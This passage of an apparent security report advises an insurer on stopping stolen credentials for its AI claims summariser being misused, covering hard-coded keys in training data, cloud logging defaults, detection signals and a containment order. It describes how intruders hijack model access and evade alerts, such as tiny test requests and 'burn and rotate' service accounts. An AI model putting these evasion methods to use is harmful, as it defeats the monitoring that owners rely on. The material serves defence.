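Leon's team searched Common Crawl because it had found that language models' suggestions to developers included hard-coding API keys, which means putting them directly in code. Leon suspects that models learn this partly from the many examples of hard-coded keys in their training data. The study does not prove this, and Leon acknowledges that other datasets, later training and the user's prompt also affect a model's suggestions.

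If Leon is right, invalidating the keys would not make a model less likely to write keys into code, because it cannot distinguish a working key from an expired or made-up one and learns the same thing from all three. Replacing a key with a label does not help much either, because the example still shows a program with its key written into the code. A company that trains a coding model would need to rewrite such examples so that the program fetches its secret from a vault or signs in without one.

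The insurer's developers only use a coding assistant, so they can give it a standing instruction never to suggest hard-coded credentials, as Leon recommends. The assistant may not always follow it, so the insurer should also scan new code before it leaves a developer's computer. The scanner has to be reasonably accurate. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 case study in which developers dismissed nearly half of a scanner's warnings as false positives and uploaded the code anyway.

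### Would managed identities make cleaning unnecessary?

If all the insurer's own applications used managed identities, they would have no secrets that could end up in a training set. For those applications, this is a strong argument for managed identities over cleaning the training data, since scanners miss some secrets. An access token might still appear in a log, but it would normally expire long before anyone trained a model on it. If the insurer could afford only one of the two projects, it should move its applications to managed identities.

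But many of the secrets in the claims files belong to other people. The insurer cannot make a repairer replace the password on its website with a managed identity, or stop a customer from including a password in a letter. In *WildCode Revisited*, 84 of the 111 conversations with real secrets included some supplied by the user.

Old data remains a problem too, because moving to managed identities does not invalidate the API key in the developer's email. Once the insurer has dealt with that key and its old client secrets, it can shift most of its attention from its own credentials to those of its customers and suppliers.

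## Detecting misuse and revoking access

The insurer could adopt every measure described so far and still have a credential stolen, for example by an intruder on the summariser's own machine. It would then need to detect the theft and revoke the thief's access, and detection is usually harder.

When a thief calls the model with the summariser's credential, the call passes Foundry's usual checks and produces no error. The provider treats it as ordinary use and bills the insurer, as Infor.pl points out. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), each call "appears legitimate in isolation", and only the pattern, speed and context show that something is wrong. CrowdStrike sells the kind of monitoring it recommends, but its point follows from how credentials work.

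The insurer can monitor the summariser more easily because its behaviour is very regular. It calls one model from one or two addresses, about 400 times in a working day, and each request contains a long claim. A general-purpose agent that chooses its own tools and works at night would be much harder to monitor.

### What each cloud records

Nobody can find a pattern in calls that nobody logged. All three clouds record management operations by default, but they treat model calls differently.

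| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by default | Management operations, such as listing keys | Management operations and ordinary model calls, without the text | Administrative operations |
| Recorded only if the customer turns it on | Model calls | Prompts and answers | Most operations that read or use data |
| What identifies the caller | The identity behind a token, but nothing for an API key | The IAM identity, including the one behind a Bedrock API key | The account behind a token, but usually only a project for an API key |

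Azure's logging default is the most likely to surprise customers. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* explains that Azure does not store a resource's logs until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. If the insurer created one only after discovering a theft, it would have no record of the thief's earlier calls. New entries can also take up to two hours to become searchable, according to Microsoft's *Enable diagnostic logging for Azure AI services*.

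Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration* notes that Azure's "Request and Response Logs" contain neither prompts nor answers. The sample entry that Graeber published gives the operation, the model, the sizes of the request and response, the caller's identity and an IP address with its last part hidden, so up to 256 addresses look the same. The insurer could spot a call from another country, but perhaps not one from a neighbouring machine in the same data centre.

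Graeber recommends putting Azure's API Management gateway in front of the model, because it can log the full address, the name of the client software and up to 8,192 bytes of each request. A 20,000-token claim might run to 80,000 bytes, so the log would keep about a tenth of it. A thief with a Foundry key can bypass the gateway and its log unless the resource's network settings block direct calls. The log would also be another store of claim documents to protect. Logging only sizes, addresses and identities is probably enough for the summariser.

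On AWS, some intruders check whether a customer is recording prompts before they start using the models, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This check is a useful warning because the summariser would never make it. Other intruders are less careful. Permiso had turned on prompt logging for its decoy account, so its researchers could read what the intruders wrote, SC Media reported.

Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide last updated in 2025, lists model execution among the activities that Google Cloud records in its default audit log. But Google generally puts runtime operations in a separate log that is off by default, so a customer should make a test call and check whether it appears in the default log.

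Azure doesn't record an identity for calls made with an API key, so once all the insurer's programs sign in through Entra ID, any successful call with a blank identity is suspicious. For a program that has to keep using a key, Graeber suggests storing the key in a vault and comparing the vault's log with the log of model calls. Each call should come within two minutes of a vault read. A call without one may be from a thief, who would have no reason to read the vault after copying the key. This works only if the program fetches the key for every call, because a program that fetches it only at start-up would trigger false alarms throughout the day.

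### Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes

The intruder in CrowdStrike's May 2026 case had a long-term access key for a cloud identity. CrowdStrike lists the intruder's steps in order, and most would have left a trace before the expensive part of the attack began.

| What the intruder did | What could have raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Looked up whose key it was and made trial requests to create servers and network rules | An application testing permissions that have nothing to do with its job |
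| Tried to call models and got errors, one of them because nobody had completed a form about the intended use | The identity's first model call, or any model call in an account that does not use AI |
| Obtained temporary credentials under a session name that resembled an ordinary console login, with an administrator policy attached | A long-term key requesting an administrator session |
| Probably signed in to the web console and submitted the form | A request for model access that no employee had made |
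| Sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | The volume, and the wide range of models and regions |

*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes the third step as raising permissions, and CrowdStrike refers to "elevated access". But CrowdStrike also states that the new credentials had the same permissions as the stolen identity. The intruder seems to have gained access to the console, where they could complete the form, but no new permissions. The stolen identity must have been far too powerful from the start.

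The flood of requests averaged more than 1,600 a second and ended when the provider's rate limits took effect. No administrator could have responded in time, so only an alarm at one of the earlier steps could have prevented it. CrowdStrike does not report how long those steps took or what the victim paid. Many of the requests were malformed and produced errors, so there were fewer answers than requests.

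The request for model access would probably have been the best alarm. Such requests are rare, and a quick message to the team shows whether one is genuine. In an account that does not use AI, an alert on the first attempted model call would have been enough, and Red Canary expects few false alarms from such an alert.

Ready-made rules can miss intruders who call a model without first listing the available ones. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alarm when the same long-term key lists the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. The intruder CrowdStrike described apparently went straight to calling a model. Wiz describes another campaign in which attackers sometimes checked whether a model was available by trying to use it.

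### How intruders stay below the threshold

Google's November 2026 study describes a group that collected API keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts, Help Net Security reports. An alarm based on cost will not catch a request that costs a fraction of a penny, but one based on the caller's network can, because it does not depend on the request's size. At the insurer, a tiny request would look odd among the long claims. Azure records the length of each request, so the insurer could set a minimum as well as a maximum. The minimum might also catch the tests that resellers run to check that a stolen service still works, which in CrowdStrike's case were often a single token long.

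The other method is what Google calls "burn and rotate". According to TechRadar, an intruder got around rate limits by repeatedly creating a service account, using it briefly and deleting it. This also defeats alarms that count each identity's calls separately. If an alarm goes off at 1,000 calls an hour, 20 accounts can each make 900, for a total of 18,000, without triggering it. The insurer should count calls across the whole Foundry resource and also raise an alarm whenever someone creates an identity. Investigators need the logs of these events because a deleted account no longer appears in the directory.

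The same intruder kept checking the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. An application has no reason to look at bills, so this can also be a warning sign.

Thieves may avoid detection simply by keeping their request volume low. For several months in 2024, Sysdig saw attackers make only hundreds of Bedrock requests a day, apart from two large spikes in July. A few hundred extra calls would be hard to notice at a company with thousands of AI users. At the insurer, they would roughly double the summariser's normal 400.

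Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that made millions of model calls with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. Limiting calls from each address would do little against a botnet because it spreads its calls over many computers, but checking calls against a list of permitted addresses would catch it on the first call.

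### Why spending alerts come late

In February 2026, a Reddit user claimed that a stolen Google Cloud key had led to $82,314 in charges over two days, compared with a normal $180 a month (The Hacker News, 2026). If the spending was steady, it came to about $1,715 an hour and passed the usual monthly total in just over six minutes. But cost data can arrive hours after the use. With an eight-hour delay, the charges would have reached about $13,700 before the owner got the first warning.

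Google told The Hacker News that it had begun to detect and block leaked keys used to access Gemini. This may help customers who don't notice a leak themselves, but they cannot know how soon Google will find a particular key.

Other signals can appear before the spending does. The table shows how they might work at the insurer.

| Signal | What is normal for the insurer | Likely cause of a false alarm |
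|---|---|---|
| A new identity, client secret or role | Changes only during planned releases | A developer fixing an urgent fault |
| A call from an unfamiliar network | One or two known addresses | The data centre changing its internet supplier |
| A newly enabled model or a request for more quota | One model, unchanged for months | A colleague trying a new model |
| Someone listing the API keys | Administrators only | An administrator opening the keys page in the portal |
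| Calls at odd hours or of unusual size | About 50 long claims an hour, in working hours | A backlog after a public holiday |

TechRadar reports that Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised enabling of an AI service as a critical security event. That seems right, because several victims in Google's study were not using AI services when the intruder arrived.

A call from an unfamiliar network is probably the insurer's strongest sign that a credential is being used elsewhere. Wiz counted about 75,000 successful model calls from 12 networks in 48 hours, in what appears to be the campaign that hit Permiso's decoy. Checking the network will not reveal an intruder who works from the summariser's own machine, so the insurer also needs to monitor the volume and timing of calls. An administrator should compare network names with a list rather than judge them by eye, because attackers can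 imitate familiar names. In one of Google's cases, the attacker registered a domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines.

The name of the client software is weaker evidence. Cabra found that most attempts in Entro's experiment with leaked keys came from scripts that identified themselves as common Python tools. But the summariser might use the same tools, and a thief can easily change the name.

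Red Canary suggests testing an alarm by temporarily lowering its threshold below normal activity, or by running a harmless imitation of the attack. The insurer could make one small call from an address not on its list and see who gets the alert and how quickly. It should lower only the alarm's threshold, because lowering the model's quota would interrupt the summaries.

### An order for containment

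Once the insurer believes that someone has stolen a credential, it should work through five steps.

**1. Disabling the identity** stops Entra ID from issuing it new tokens, whichever of its credentials the thief holds. The insurer can do this in one action and reverse it later. Deleting the service principal would be worse, because the investigators need to see its credentials and roles. If the thief is using a Foundry API key, there is no identity to disable, so the insurer has to start by replacing the key or turning off key-based access.

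On AWS, deactivating a stolen access key does not stop temporary credentials like those in CrowdStrike's case, which can keep working for up to 36 hours. A policy that denies the IAM user all actions stops these too, because AWS checks the user's permissions on each request. When several people share a role, Red Canary recommends denying access only to the compromised person, if the logs and policies make it possible to distinguish that person from the others, so that everyone else can keep working.

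**2. Removing added credentials and roles.** Any credentials or roles the intruder added are harmless while the identity is disabled, but would work again as soon as the insurer re-enabled it. To find them, administrators should compare the identity with a written record of what it should have. This step comes before replacing the keys because an intruder who can still list keys can read the new ones.

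3. The insurer should regenerate both of the Foundry resource's keys and any other secret the identity could read, such as a password stored in a project's connections. If no program needs the Foundry keys, turning off access by key is better than regenerating them.

**Step 4 is to deal with live tokens.** A token issued just before step 1 may work for about another hour, or up to a day if it belongs to a managed identity. Neither continuous access evaluation nor removing the role is sure to stop it sooner. The insurer can block a token copied to another network by setting the Foundry resource to accept calls only from known addresses. It should also check whether anyone listed the keys after step 3 and, if so, replace them again.

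Blocking tokens before disabling the identity would achieve less, because the thief could request new ones and try them against other services. If the bill is rising quickly, two administrators can do both at once.

**5. Search for other identities.** The investigators should list everything the intruder did with the stolen identity, including accounts created, roles assigned, keys listed and secrets read. They should look for changes to existing roles as well as new accounts, and repeat the same steps for each identity they find. In a January 2026 cryptomining case, CrowdStrike found that the intruder had created an administrator account and also changed two existing roles so that an outside account could use them.

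The search comes last because it can take days, and the thief could keep using the model throughout. There is a reasonable argument for searching first, because disabling one identity warns an intruder who holds several, and they may switch to another or create more. This can happen quickly. In Sysdig's case of the Lambda function, an intruder gained administrator access within minutes. If the intruder is quietly reading data and seems to hold many identities, it may be worth spending a few hours finding them all and disabling them together. Waiting is hard to justify when someone is running up a large model bill or making illegal images.

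### Interrupting the summariser

Suppose the insurer has not yet restricted access by location, and an alarm shows the data-centre summariser's identity calling the model from a foreign network. An administrator can disable that copy's service principal at once without stopping any summaries, because the copy is only a standby and the main copy has its own managed identity. If both copies had shared one service principal, disabling it would have stopped both.

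Misuse of the main summariser's managed identity is harder to deal with, because the thief is probably running code on the summariser's machine and could use any new identity the machine was given. The insurer has to disconnect the machine, remove the identity's role, check that the thief has not also reached the standby, and start the standby. The insurer can then rebuild the main machine from a clean copy.

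If the standby does not work, claims handlers have to read whole files. At 50 claims an hour, with ten extra minutes per claim and staff paid £24 an hour, the interruption costs about £200 an hour. The table compares this with the most a thief could spend on the summariser's model at £4 per million tokens.

| Quota (tokens per minute) | Most a thief could spend in an hour | Cost of an hour without summaries |
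|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | £12 | £200 |
| 500,000 | £120 | £200 |
| 5,000,000 | £1,200 | £200 |

The insurer would save money with the smallest quota by spending half an hour preparing the standby before cutting off the thief, but with the largest it should stop the service immediately. This comparison leaves out the harm from prohibited content, and a thief who used up the whole quota would interrupt the summaries anyway. A short delay is therefore defensible only if the stolen identity is limited to inference and the thief appears to be only running up a modest bill. The insurer should immediately disable any identity that can list keys or read the claims archive, whatever the interruption costs.

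The insurer should set these rules beforehand and give the administrator on call the authority to apply them. Otherwise, the thief will keep using the model in the early hours of Tuesday while someone looks for a manager who can approve stopping the summaries.
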